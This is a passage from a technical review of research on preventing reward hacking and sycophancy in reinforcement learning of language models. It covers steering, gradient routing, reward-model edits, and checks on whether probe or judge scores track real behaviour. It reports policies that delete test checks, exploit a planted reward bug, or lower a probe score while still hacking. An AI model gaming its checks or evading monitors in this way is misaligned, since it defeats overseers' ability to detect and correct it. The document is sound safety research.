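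| −0.3 | Yes | 0.70 | −0.26 |
| −0.15 | Yes | 0.85 | +0.13 |
| 0 | Yes | 1.00 | +0.53 |
| 0.15 | No | 0.15 | −1.71 |
| 0.3 | Yes | 1.30 | +1.31 |

The bonus depends on how strongly the rollout was steered, not on its text, so no judge or probe has to read it. This saves compute, but a rollout gets the bonus even if the steering had no visible effect, and the update also reinforces anything else that v changes. The method could also reinforce reward hacking, because if v pointed towards honest work, a rollout that still hacked at the highest β would get the largest reward in its group.

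### Correcting for the steering

The steered rollouts don't come from the distribution that the update is supposed to improve. The usual correction is importance weighting, which multiplies each sample's contribution by a ratio:

w = probability under the unsteered policy / probability under the steered policy

Suppose the unsteered policy would choose a certain token 2 percent of the time and steering raises this to 10 percent. Each appearance of the token in a steered sample then gets a weight of 0.02/0.10 = 0.2. In 100 steered samples the token appears about 10 times, for a weighted total of about 2, the same as in 100 unsteered samples.

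This also means that a full correction removes much of the intended benefit of steering. If steering makes a behaviour 200 times more common, each example of it gets a weight of 1/200. The behaviour appears regularly in training, which makes the updates less erratic, but on average the policy learns from it about as slowly as before.

Zhang and colleagues leave out this correction. GRPO already uses a different ratio, which compares each token's current probability with its probability when the policy generated the rollout, and it limits the update if the two differ too much. Zhang and colleagues compute both probabilities without steering, so the ratio starts at 1 for every token, even one that the unsteered policy would almost never generate. The limit therefore does not correct the mismatch between steered sampling and the unsteered policy. In effect, the policy partly learns by imitating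 its own best steered answers.

They call the rollouts on-policy because the current model wrote them, but with steering applied, only the weights match the current policy. They do show that the mismatch is smaller than with prompting or rewriting. Even at the largest steering strength used in training, the original model assigned a higher probability to steered text than to text produced by either of those methods.

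Their proof that steering can speed up learning covers a simplified problem with a fixed list of actions, and it assumes that the positively and negatively steered policies average out to the unsteered one. Under that assumption, steering can at most double any action's probability, and a group drawn half from each policy contains a rare action no more often than an ordinary group does. The proof therefore doesn't apply to the 1-in-1,000 behaviour, where the evidence for steering comes from experiments.

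Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to explain its answers at an expert level on MMLU-Pro, a test covering many subjects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the original model's explanations at 26.3 for expertise. Plain GRPO with a judge's reward for expertise raised this to 30.6, and steering raised it to 64.3. Accuracy was also higher with steering, at 75.4 percent compared with 63.5. In a test of sycophancy, where the prompts contained misleading statements from the user, the original model answered 23.6 percent of questions correctly. Steered training raised this to 64.2 percent, the best result of any method they compared.

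Some of the improvement may have little to do with the chosen behaviour. Models trained towards expert and elementary explanations solved 83.6 and 84.5 percent of MATH benchmark problems, compared with about 75 and 74 percent for GRPO with a style reward. Opposite styles are unlikely to help equally, so more varied rollouts are a more likely cause.

### Clean and steered routes

Zeng, Jing and colleagues (2026) try to get that variety in *Activation-Space Exploration for Visual and Textual Reasoning with RLVR*. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic check such as comparing the final answer with the known one. For each problem, the policy writes two rollouts without steering (the "clean" route) and two on each of three steered routes.

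Zeng and colleagues compute the three directions from the training rollouts. They pair correct and incorrect answers to the same problem, subtract their activations, sort the differences into three clusters and average each cluster. They update the directions as new pairs accumulate. Reusing training rollouts is less dangerous here than with a penalty, because noise in a direction worsens the search but doesn't affect the reward, which depends only on whether the answer is correct.

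Unlike Zhang and colleagues, they apply the importance ratio to each token, with a cap on large weights. Without the cap, a token with a probability of 0.5 under the unsteered policy and 0.01 under the steered one would have a weight of 50, and a few such tokens could dominate the update.

Weighting each token separately corrects for steering's effect on the choice of that token, but not for its effect on the text before it. A full correction would multiply the ratios of all the tokens so far, but 500 ratios of 0.9 multiply to about 10⁻²³, so the rollout would have almost no effect on the update. *Policy Gradient Steering* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2026) acknowledges the same gap for game-playing policies, where a ratio for each action doesn't correct for the situations that earlier actions led to.

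Qwen3-1.7B trained with steering averaged 30.3 percent on six maths benchmarks when tested without it, compared with 25.5 percent after plain GRPO. The gain was smaller for Qwen3-8B, which averaged 50.8 percent compared with 49.0. Steering made training steps 1 to 7 percent longer in the two smaller models that Zeng and colleagues timed.

About half of the gain in the 1.7-billion-parameter model didn't require the right directions. Three random directions produced an average accuracy of 27.8 percent, and reversing the learned directions produced 27.9 percent. This supports the idea that variety explains some of VSPO's accuracy gains. It also means an improvement over plain GRPO isn't evidence that a direction represents what its name suggests.

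A difference of means can also fail to change the decision it targets. Two rollouts have identical activations until their texts diverge, so the contrast between them reflects what happened after the choice. Poupart and colleagues show this in a small network that can reach a goal by an upper or a lower route. Adding the difference of means left the probability of the upper route at 41 percent, compared with 43 percent without steering. They then built a vector from policy gradients, which indicate how to change the activation to make the rewarded action more likely. This vector raised the probability to 82 percent. They tested the method on this task, chess and simulated football, but not on language models.

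### Splitting the gradient

Another option is to sample normally and change what the policy learns from the rollouts. Let u be a direction of length 1 associated with reward hacking, and let G be the gradient for a weight matrix that writes to the residual stream. G can be divided into two parts:

G = uuᵀG + (I − uuᵀ)G

The first part changes the matrix's output along u, and the second changes the rest of its output. If one column of G is (3, 1) and u is (0.6, 0.8), their dot product is 2.6. The part along u is 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.56, 2.08), and the remainder is (1.44, −1.08). For a subspace of several directions, UUᵀ replaces uuᵀ, where the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace.

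The proposal is to apply only the remainder to the model's weights and put the part along u into an adapter, a small set of added weights that researchers could watch during training and delete afterwards. The direction wouldn't affect the reward, so the policy would gain no reward by evading it.

This version is still a proposal, and it seems to have two problems. Filtering the gradient stops a matrix from learning to write along u, but its existing weights can still write more along u if other updates change the matrix's input. Common optimisers such as Adam also rescale each weight's update separately. Adam's first step would turn (1.44, −1.08) into roughly (1, −1), whose dot product with u is −0.2 instead of 0, so researchers would also have to filter the final update.

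#### Keeping a trusted part

Deng and colleagues did the reverse by restricting the gradient to a trusted subspace taken from clean training. They tested this on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with subspaces of 1, 5 and 10 directions. The table shows the average true reward, measured without the loophole.

| Training | Peak | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.000 |
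| Restricted to 1 direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Restricted to 5 directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Restricted to 10 directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

These differences are large, but the last column may overstate the method's benefit. The runs with 5 and 10 directions avoided hacking only until about step 200, and the batch settings imply that two epochs take about 190 steps. Restricting the gradient this severely could also delay hacking regardless of which directions were kept. Deng and colleagues, who call the study preliminary, didn't test this with a random subspace of the same size.

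#### Separating flagged rollouts

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests the removable adapter but divides the gradient by rollout instead of by direction. Its method, GRAFT, adds two adapters to a frozen model. Rollouts flagged by a monitor update only the "forget" adapter, while all others update both. After training, the researchers delete the forget adapter.

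They trained Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles in which the model also returns the function that tests its answer. The monitor caught every trivial replacement of that function but no other kind of hack. With a penalty, the policy stopped making trivial replacements and learned to remove one of the function's checks instead, which it did in about 26 percent of rollouts. With GRAFT, the policy made trivial replacements in up to 38 percent of rollouts during training, but hacking of all kinds fell to nearly zero once the forget adapter was deleted. The model's solve rate was also about 16 percentage points higher than before training. When both adapters learned from every rollout, deleting one left hacking at about 22 percent, so separating the flagged rollouts accounted for most of the reduction in hacking.

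The monitor didn't affect the reward, so the policy had no incentive to switch to hacks the monitor couldn't detect. It could have one if undetected hacks earned more reward, since those update both adapters. Ward and colleagues also chose environments where penalties were known to fail, and they used simple rules as monitors, not probes or language models.

Ward and colleagues compared GRAFT with preventative steering, which does use an activation direction. It adds the hacking direction throughout training and removes it afterwards, so that training puts less pressure on the policy to learn hacking itself. Preventative steering reduced hacking but did not eliminate it, and the resulting model solved fewer puzzles than the one trained with GRAFT. They also mention a blog post that uses steering vectors to initialise two adapters, which is the closest work to the untested proposal.

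### Editing the reward model

When the reward comes from a reward model, a network trained to score answers, researchers can correct that model. Its last layer is often a vector w, which gives the reward r = w·h, where h is the answer's final activation. If hacked answers move h in a direction that raises r, researchers can change w to remove the advantage.

Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, do this without any further training. They start with pairs of good and hacked answers to the same question and keep the pairs in which the reward model prefers the hacked one. For each type of hack, they average the shift from the good activation to the hacked one and scale it to length 1. If U contains perpendicular directions that span these shifts, then P = UUᵀ and the new reward vector is

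w_new = w − αPw

Suppose w = (2, 1) and the only hacking direction is (0.6, 0.8). Their dot product is 2, so Pw = (1.2, 1.6). A good answer at (3, 1) and a hacked one at (3.6, 1.8) have these rewards:

| α | Reward vector | Good answer | Hacked answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 1) | 7 | 9 |
| 1 | (0.8, −0.6) | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1.25 | (0.5, −1) | 0.5 | 0 |

Setting α to 1 removes the hacking direction's effect on the reward, and a larger α makes the reward model penalise that direction. Liu and colleagues chose values from 1.10 to 2.50 for their eight reward models, so all eight edited models penalised it.

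#### How they separated the data

Their benchmark contains 784 professional pairs, which cover law, policy and compliance, and 419 general-purpose pairs. They used 20 percent of the professional pairs to choose the types of hack to target and to compute the directions, 10 percent to choose α, and 70 percent for testing. They used all the general-purpose pairs for testing.

Liu and colleagues report that, on the targeted types of hack, the edited models preferred the good answer 21.1 percentage points more often on average. Their results for individual models imply a larger gain, from 62 to 86 percent. But GPT-5-mini wrote the hacked answers in both the extraction and test portions of the professional data, so the directions may partly represent its rewriting style.

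Results on the general-purpose pairs, which are a better test of transfer, were mixed. On average across the eight models, the preference for good answers rose by 5.7 points when the alternative was off-topic and fell by 1.1 points when it was polished but flawed. Across all the hack types that the edit didn't target, five models improved and three got worse by up to 1.9 points, although Liu and colleagues write in the text that all eight improved. They also report gains on a separate benchmark, RM-Bench, but they considered its scores when choosing α, so it isn't an independent test.

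They didn't use the edited reward models to train a policy, which could find other features that w still rewards.

### Choosing where to intervene

Only steered sampling supplies examples of a behaviour the policy rarely shows. The other options depend on the policy to produce the behaviour on its own, but they may suit discouraging a behaviour that is already common.

| Option | What it needs | What it leaves uncorrected |
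|---|---|---|
| Steered rollouts without importance weights | A vector that reliably produces the behaviour | The mismatch with the unsteered policy, and hacks that earn the full task reward |
| Steered rollouts with a weight for each token | Correct and incorrect rollouts for the same problems, and a reliable automatic check | The effect of steering on earlier tokens, and mistakes in the check |
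| Gradient restricted to a trusted subspace | Clean training examples | Shortcuts that the policy can learn within the subspace |
| Gradient with a suspect subspace removed (proposed) | Directions that cover the behaviour | Hacks that use other directions, and indirect changes along the removed ones |
| Flagged rollouts confined to a removable adapter | A monitor that catches some hacks, and in some environments separate training without the adapter | Undetected hacks that the other adapter learns |
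| Edited reward model | Access to its last layer, and matched good and hacked answers | Weaknesses missing from those answers, including any that a policy finds during training |

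## Checking whether the behaviour changed or only the score

Penalising a projection during training usually lowers it, but a lower projection is weak evidence that the behaviour changed. The updates reinforce whatever lowers the score, and a policy can learn to lower it without changing the behaviour it is meant to detect. Suppose an answer's projection is 6, with 3 coming from flattery and 3 from an enthusiastic tone. A policy that drops the tone but keeps the flattery halves its score and is as sycophantic as before. A judge's score has the same problem if the judge supplied the penalty.

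Researchers therefore need a separate measure of the behaviour. Comparing it with the score gives four possible outcomes:

| Score | Behaviour | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Improves | Improves | The direction follows the behaviour well enough to train on, or something else in the training improved both |
| Improves | Doesn't improve | The policy changed features that affect the score but not the behaviour |
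| Doesn't improve | Improves | Another part of the reward did the work, or the direction doesn't follow the behaviour on this task |
| Doesn't improve | Doesn't improve | The penalty was too small, or it seldom applied |

The score alone does not distinguish the top two rows. In the third row, a researcher who trusts the score might abandon training that worked.

### A probe score that rose while accuracy fell

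The clearest example of the second row comes from a task whose answers can be checked exactly. Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must write an equation that combines three or four numbers to reach a target. They first rewarded the model for correct equations, then trained a linear probe on the activation at the end of its reasoning to predict whether the equation would be right. On new problems, the probe had an AUROC of 0.98.

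Next they made the probe's prediction the only reward and trained for another 100 steps. A program still scored the equations, giving 1 for a correct equation and 0.1 for a wrong one in the right format, but these scores no longer affected the updates.

| Step | Average probe score | Average from the checking program |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| 40 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.39 |
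| 99 | 0.99 | 0.32 |

A pilot run of 20 steps would have looked harmless. A second run, started from an earlier version of the model, went wrong within 20 steps. Its probe score rose from 0.47 to 0.86, while the program's average fell from 0.30 to 0.19.

Yeung and Ramaswamy traced the failure to writing style. They counted seven features of structured reasoning, such as "step by step" and "therefore". In the model trained on correct equations, 15 percent of answers had at least three of these features, and answers with more of them were more likely to be correct (a correlation of 0.32). After the second run with the probe as the reward, every answer had at least three, and the correlation was 0.03. The probe had partly learned to detect a style that used to accompany correct answers, and the policy learned to write in that style without getting the arithmetic right.

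This result comes from one puzzle and a very small model, and using a probe as the whole reward puts more optimisation pressure on its score than using it as a penalty does. But the probe was very accurate before training, so a high AUROC on held-out rollouts isn't enough to show that training changed the behaviour.

### A judge and a persona vector that disagreed

Sycophancy is harder to check than arithmetic. In a 2026 course project, a Stanford student tested whether a judge's sycophancy score and a persona vector's projection would change together during reinforcement learning.

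The student trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO for 200 steps on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, with four rollouts per question. Each question had two options, and the user always began by claiming to be pretty sure of the wrong one. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, rated from 0 to 100 how far each response deferred to the user's belief. The persona vector was extracted with the standard method and passed a steering test, in which adding it at a strength of 2 raised a judge's sycophancy score from 4 to 90 while the text stayed coherent.

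There were three rewards, where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, J is the judge's score and p is the projection at layer 20:

- correctness only: r = c
- judge penalty: r = c − J/100
- combined penalty: r = c − J/100 − (p + 15.96)/2.22

The numbers −15.96 and 2.22 are the mean and standard deviation of the original model's projections. The table gives the changes from the original model on 200 held-out prompts.

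| Reward | Correct answers (percentage points) | Judge's score | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | +3.5 | −2.97 | −0.06 |
| Judge penalty, seed 0 | +5.0 | −4.43 | +0.292 |
| Judge penalty, seed 1 | +8.0 | −7.48 | +0.216 |
| Combined penalty | +0.5 | −1.69 | −2.76 |

With the judge penalty, the judge's score fell and the projection rose in both seeds. Both changes were statistically significant across prompts, but the projection rose by only about a tenth of a standard deviation. With the combined penalty, the projection fell by 2.76, or 1.24 standard deviations, while the judge's score did not change significantly (p = 0.38).

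The weights in the combined reward may explain much of this. Lowering the projection by one standard deviation raised the reward as much as lowering the judge's score from 100 to 0, so the policy could gain far more reward by lowering the projection. The student tried no other weights. A smaller penalty on the projection might have lowered both the projection and the judge's score.

#### Did the text change, or the activations?

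To separate changes in the text from representation drift, the student projected the trained model's answers twice, once with the original model as the reading model and once with the trained model.

| Reward | Original model reads | Trained model reads |
|---|---|---|
| Judge penalty, seed 0 | +0.32 | +0.29 |
| Combined penalty | −2.01 | −2.76 |

The original model's weights never changed, so the +0.32 must come from the text. The trained model gave almost the same figure, so the new weights added almost nothing. The judge and the projection therefore gave conflicting results for the same text. Nothing here suggests that the policy's activations retained sycophancy that the judge could not detect from the text.

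With the combined penalty, about 73 percent of the fall in the score came from changes in the text and the rest from changes in the weights. The reward used the score read from the original model, so the extra fall of 0.75 in the trained model's activations did not increase the reward and must have been a side effect of the updates. Freezing the reading model doesn't prevent this drift, and a monitor that reads the trained model afterwards would give falsely reassuring scores.

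#### Which score was right?

The student's tables contain a third measure, the number of correct answers, which helps to settle this. There are two options and the user always prefers the wrong one, so nearly every wrong answer is also an agreement with the user. Out of 200 answers, the judge penalty produced 10 more correct ones in one seed and 16 more in the other. The correctness reward produced 7 more, and the combined penalty produced 1 more. So the model probably gave in to the user less often in the runs where its projection rose. If so, the judge measured the behaviour more accurately than the persona vector did, and the combined penalty improved only the score.

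Each of these differences amounts to a handful of answers. Accuracy can also mislead here because the user was wrong in every training and test prompt, so a policy could have improved by learning to contradict whatever the user said. Prompts in which the user is right half the time, like those in Wong and colleagues' medical environment, would expose this.

The judge's average may also overstate the improvement. It fell mainly because responses with middling scores moved to the bottom of the scale, while most of the most deferential responses, which matter most, stayed near 100. The same judge supplied both the penalty and the test scores, and the student reports no comparison with human ratings.

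A student project with one model, one task and one trait can't establish how often persona vectors fail in reinforcement learning. The combined penalty had only one seed, and the p-values reflect variation between prompts, not between training runs. The write-up is also inconsistent about whether the vector comes from activations averaged over the response or from the last token, so the vector may not have matched the averaged activations it was used to score. The experiment's design, with two scores, two reading models and an answer key, needs few resources, and larger studies could copy it.

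### Checks during a run

Waiting until the end of training to look for these problems wastes compute and makes them harder to trace. Five checks can reveal most of them earlier.

| Check | Warning sign | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on freshly labelled rollouts | Recall falls well below its value before training | Collect the missed kind of hack on the extraction prompts, recompute the direction and go back to a checkpoint from before the fall |
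| Projections from both reading models | On the same text, the current policy's projections fall further than the frozen copy's | Use the frozen copy for the penalty, and stop treating the current policy's projections as a monitor until they pass a new test |
| Cosine between the original direction and one extracted again from the current policy | It falls below the cosine between directions from two halves of the original data | Use the new direction only if it does better on labelled rollouts |
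| Share of rollouts flagged | A sharp fall or steady rise | Label some flagged and some unflagged rollouts to find out whether the behaviour or the detector changed |
| A sample read by people | Repeated phrases, strange formats or high rewards for poor answers | Pause the run and correct the reward before continuing |

The checks need to be frequent. In Yeung and Ramaswamy's first run, the two scores were almost equal at step 30 and 0.56 apart at step 60. Checking every 100 steps would have revealed the problem only when training was over.

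#### Recall

Recall matters most because the penalty depends on it, and it can collapse during training, as it did for the biography probe. It also takes the most work to check, because someone has to label unflagged rollouts as well as flagged ones. Labelling only the flagged rollouts reveals false positives but not missed hacks.

Suppose that the last 20 steps produced 5,120 rollouts and the detector flagged 500 of them. A researcher labels 100 flagged and 100 unflagged rollouts, and finds 60 hacks in one sample and 3 in the other. Scaling up gives 300 hacks caught and about 139 missed:

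recall = 300 / (300 + 139) ≈ 68%

But finding 3 hacks in 100 rollouts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.6 to 8.5 percent, so the number of missed hacks could be between about 29 and 394, and recall could be anywhere from 43 to 91 percent. Labelling 600 unflagged rollouts and finding 18 hacks would narrow the range for recall to between 58 and 78 percent. Most of the labelling budget should therefore go to unflagged rollouts, especially those with high rewards, since high-reward rollouts influence the policy most. The researcher should sample high-reward and low-reward rollouts separately and weight each group by its size when calculating recall.

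#### Two reading models and the share flagged

If the projections from the frozen copy and the current policy fall together, the text has changed, but not necessarily for the better. In the student's judge-penalty run, the projections from both models rose by similar amounts, but the rise probably had nothing to do with more sycophancy. If both sets of projections stay level while labelled hacks become more common, the direction is missing the new hacks, and using a different model to read the text won't help.

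The share of flagged rollouts takes no extra work to record, but it is ambiguous by itself. A fall from 20 to 2 percent could mean that the policy has nearly stopped hacking or that the detector now misses most hacks. Testing the detector on a fixed set of old labelled rollouts can help to tell which. If the detector reads the current policy's activations and its recall on the old hacks has fallen, representation drift is at least part of the reason for the drop in flags. If it reads activations from a frozen copy of the policy, its scores on the old set never change, so only labels on new rollouts are informative.

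#### Why a cosine of 0.99 isn't enough

Wu and Tang conclude from their cosines of at least 0.99 that the original directions remain valid probes after training. But the cosine was this high for all three directions, including deception, whose scores for hacking and honest rollouts overlapped heavily. A very stable direction can evidently still be a poor detector of hacking.

A direction can stop detecting hacks even if extracting it again gives the same result, because the cosine compares only the two directions, while detection depends on where the rollouts' activations lie. For example, let the direction be (1, 0), with early hacks near (5, 0) and honest answers near (1, 0). Later the policy finds another kind of hack, with activations near (1, 4). These hacks score about 1 along this direction, the same as honest answers. Extracting the direction again from the original sentences doesn't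 use the new hacks, so it still gives (1, 0) and a cosine of exactly 1.

Even a small change in angle can affect the scores. Two directions with a cosine of 0.99 are about 8 degrees apart, so each has a component of 0.14 perpendicular to the other. If two rollouts differ by 20 along that perpendicular axis, switching directions changes the gap between their scores by about 2.8. A high cosine therefore rules out very little, though a low one is a useful warning that the model now represents the extraction sentences differently.

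#### Reading rollouts

Before seeing the scores, people should read some rollouts chosen at random and some chosen because they earned a high reward without being flagged. If fifty random rollouts show no problem, the true rate could still be nearly 6 percent, so this check won't reliably find rare hacks. It works well for changes that affect the whole policy. Yeung and Ramaswamy report that every hacked answer opened with "Let me analyze this step by step", which a reader would notice within minutes.

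### The final test

The final test should use a measure that played no part in training, where possible a program, an answer key or human labels. A language model other than the training judge is only partly independent, because different judges seem to share weaknesses. Wong and colleagues studied three coding runs in which the policy trained against Qwen3-235B and that judge's accuracy fell by 43 percent. When they gave the same rollouts to three judges that had not been used in training, accuracy fell by 34 percent for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 33 percent for Kimi K2.5 and 30 percent for GLM 5.1. The intervals are wide, but each excludes zero. A final test with any of these three judges would have missed many of the hacks.

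#### New prompts and domains

The test prompts should be new and include at least one kind of change that didn't appear in training. Wong and colleagues always named the test function `run_tests()` during training, but in the final test they picked from eleven other names, such as `verify_answer`. Changing the name would expose a policy that had only learned to avoid defining anything called `run_tests()`. For sycophancy, a comparable change would be moving from quiz questions to feedback on the user's essay.

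A longer run can also test whether a method only delays the behaviour. Wong and colleagues extended their runs on easy problems from 400 to 800 steps and saw only minor differences in hacking and performance. They didn't have the budget to extend their other runs.

#### Capability tests

A policy can stop misbehaving by becoming worse at everything, so the final test must also include ordinary tasks. Wu and Tang removed the model's write access for these tests so that a faked test couldn't count as a solution. On MBPP, a set of coding problems from outside the training data, Phi-4-mini solved 51.0 percent after training with the multiplicative penalty. It solved 48.2 percent after training without a penalty and 52.4 percent after training with the loophole closed.

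Small capability tests can miss real losses. The Stanford student measured trivia accuracy at 49.7 percent before training with the judge penalty and 50.0 percent after. With 300 questions, a difference of up to about 8 points could be chance if the two sets of answers were independent. Both models answered the same questions, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise. The student reports no capability results for the combined penalty, which changed the projection most.

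Treating repeated answers to the same question as independent can make a result look more certain than it is. In another experiment, Yeung and Ramaswamy multiplied the probe's score by the checking program's, and the share of correct first equations was 2.8 points higher than with the program's reward alone. Treating all 8,000 test rollouts as independent gave p < 0.001, but using one rollout for each of the 500 problems gave p of about 0.18, and they sensibly decline to claim an improvement. Averaging the 16 rollouts for each problem, then comparing the two models problem by problem, would use all the data without treating those rollouts as independent.

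#### Comparison runs

Even a real improvement in behaviour may have little to do with the chosen direction. Any penalty alters the rewards, and reinforcement learning can improve a model even when the rewards are random. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) took a partly trained version of OLMo-2-7B and trained it further with random rewards. The training prompts kept an instruction to solve a maths problem but replaced the problem with random tokens. In the best of 32 runs, accuracy on real arithmetic problems rose from 20.5 to 68.5 percent, although neither the rewards nor the prompts contained any information about correct answers. When the prompts also lacked the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5 and 23 percent.

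Mao and colleagues suggest that random updates can bring out abilities the model already has. Earlier work attributed such gains to leaked test questions or to details of the training algorithm. Whichever explanation is right, scoring higher than an untrained model is poor evidence that the reward was informative. The best run is not a fair summary either. In a related experiment with 16 runs, the best run's score rose from 13.5 to 80.0 percent, but the average gain was 4.5 points.

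Three comparisons would help to isolate what a direction contributes:

- **A random direction.** The penalty keeps the same layer, tokens, normalisation and strength, but uses a direction drawn at random. This measures the effect of changing the rewards in an arbitrary but consistent way. Researchers should try several, because a single random direction may happen to follow length or even hacking.
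- **An irrelevant direction.** A direction for formality or verbosity comes from the same extraction procedure and reflects a real feature of the text. If penalising it works equally well, the intended concept wasn't needed.
- **A judge of equal cost.** This shows whether reading activations is a better use of the money than reading the text.

Wu and Tang used their control directions only as detectors and didn't train policies with penalties based on them. If projections onto a control direction were unrelated to hacking, the multiplicative penalty would still leave successful hacks with a higher average reward than honest failures, so penalizing that direction should delay the collapse but not prevent it. If it did prevent the collapse, there would be much less reason to credit the shortcut direction. Wong and colleagues included a similar comparison, using a simulated monitor with 50 percent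 accuracy that flags rollouts regardless of whether they are hacks.

A fair comparison between a probe and a judge gives both the same budget. In the December 2025 coding benchmark, collecting activations added about 0.4 GPU-seconds per rollout, which is enough compute to run a small judge on every rollout or a larger one on a sample. The probe's budget should also include labelling the extraction data. Leaving this out favours the probe, as it did in the estimate that RLFR cut costs by a factor of 90.

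### How little three seeds establish

In the coding experiments, a run usually either stays mostly honest or collapses into hacking. Thousands of test answers from one run measure that run precisely, but they count as only one observation for predicting what the next seed will do.

If the true chance of collapse is q, the chance of seeing no collapse in n independent runs is (1 − q)ⁿ. As with Wu and Tang's 20 validation pairs, setting this to 5 percent gives a one-sided 95 percent bound:

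q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs, none of which collapsed | Collapse rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

Wong and colleagues reran the three original seeds for their coding probe and found no outbreaks of hacking. Those three runs alone can't rule out that the method fails more often than it works.

The strength of the evidence from three surviving runs also depends on how often runs collapse without the penalty. On Wong and colleagues' easy problems, 60 percent did, so if the penalty had no effect, all three runs would still survive about 6 percent of the time (0.4³). On the hard problems, every run without the penalty collapsed, so three survivals there would be much better evidence that the penalty does something, though the failure rate with it could still be high.

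Comparing two methods takes even more runs. Suppose all three runs with one method collapse and none with the other do. If the methods were equally reliable, a split this extreme in the predicted direction would have a 5 percent chance, and three runs each can't produce stronger evidence than that. With ten runs each, the same calculation gives about 1.6 percent for five collapses against none. Ten seeds per method, which Wong and colleagues use, is a reasonable minimum for finding large differences, but it is too few to rank methods that fail 10 and 20 percent of the time.

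Fewer seeds may be enough when the behaviour changes gradually, as sycophancy did in the medical environment. In that case, researchers have to report the spread between runs, which they can barely estimate from one or two seeds.

### When the reward can be verified

This testing may be unnecessary if a simpler check could replace the probe. In 2026, an independent researcher argued from a small experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct that a simpler check is usually enough when a program can verify the reward.

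The model had to work out sums such as 25 − 12 − 18. The researcher planted a bug that made the reward program also accept the answer obtained by treating every minus sign as a plus. The policy never exploited it, so the researcher made the hack easier to discover by printing the bug's answer in the prompt as someone's previous attempt, adding an example that copied such an answer, and lengthening the sums to eight terms. Within about five training steps, every answer exploited the bug and true accuracy had fallen from 64 percent to zero.

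The researcher then labelled rollouts from the hacked model and trained a probe at each layer, with separate prompts for training and testing. These are the results for the best probe and for several simpler ways of detecting the hack:

| Detector | Result |
|---|---|
| Probe on the average activation over the answer | AUROC 0.998 |
| Probe on the last token of the prompt | AUROC 0.565 |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | AUROC 0.54 |
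| Size of the number in the answer | AUROC 0.98 |
| Model's own probability for its answer | AUROC 0.91 |
| Checking whether the answer equals the number in the prompt | 100% correct |

The probe performed very well, but it wasn't useful because comparing two numbers worked better and took almost no compute. It also couldn't give early warning, because it was close to chance before the model started to write and the hack itself was only a few tokens long.

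The researcher then tried to produce a less visible hack by rewarding only answers with at least four lines of working. The program didn't check whether the working was right, so a policy could have written plausible steps and still copied the number. But the hacking rate reached 6 percent only once and returned to zero, while true accuracy rose from 78 to 91 percent. The researcher concludes that hacks on verifiable tasks tend to be either obvious enough for a simple check to catch or too rare for training to reinforce.

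The conclusion is sound for the bare copies, because there is no reason to build a probe if a one-line program identifies the hack. But the researcher could write that program only because they had planted the bug and knew what to look for. In a real run, the reward program is the check, and hacking succeeds because that program has a flaw nobody has noticed. A probe for shortcuts in general might still flag the hack, which is the argument for using sentences from outside coding, as Wu and Tang did. This experiment couldn't test that, because its probe learned from labelled examples of the same hack it had to find.

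The absence of a disguised hack is weaker evidence. It comes from one run with a very small model that could already solve most of the sums, so it could earn high reward honestly. Wu and Tang's policies returned to hacking when honest work earned little reward, and Wong and colleagues also saw less hacking on easier problems. A harder task or a more capable model might have produced the fake working.

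The argument also doesn't cover rewards that are very expensive to verify, such as those for the factual claims in RLFR. The researcher thinks probes might be worth having for rewards with no reliable check at all, such as those for honesty or good advice. But even for these rewards, a probe may depend on the same words that a judge would read. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested probes for sycophancy, bias and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). When the probes had relied on explicit evidence of the behaviour, such as a system prompt or written reasoning, filtering out those tokens lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. Before using a probe on rewards that nobody can verify, researchers should therefore test it on rollouts without such evidence and give a judge the same text.
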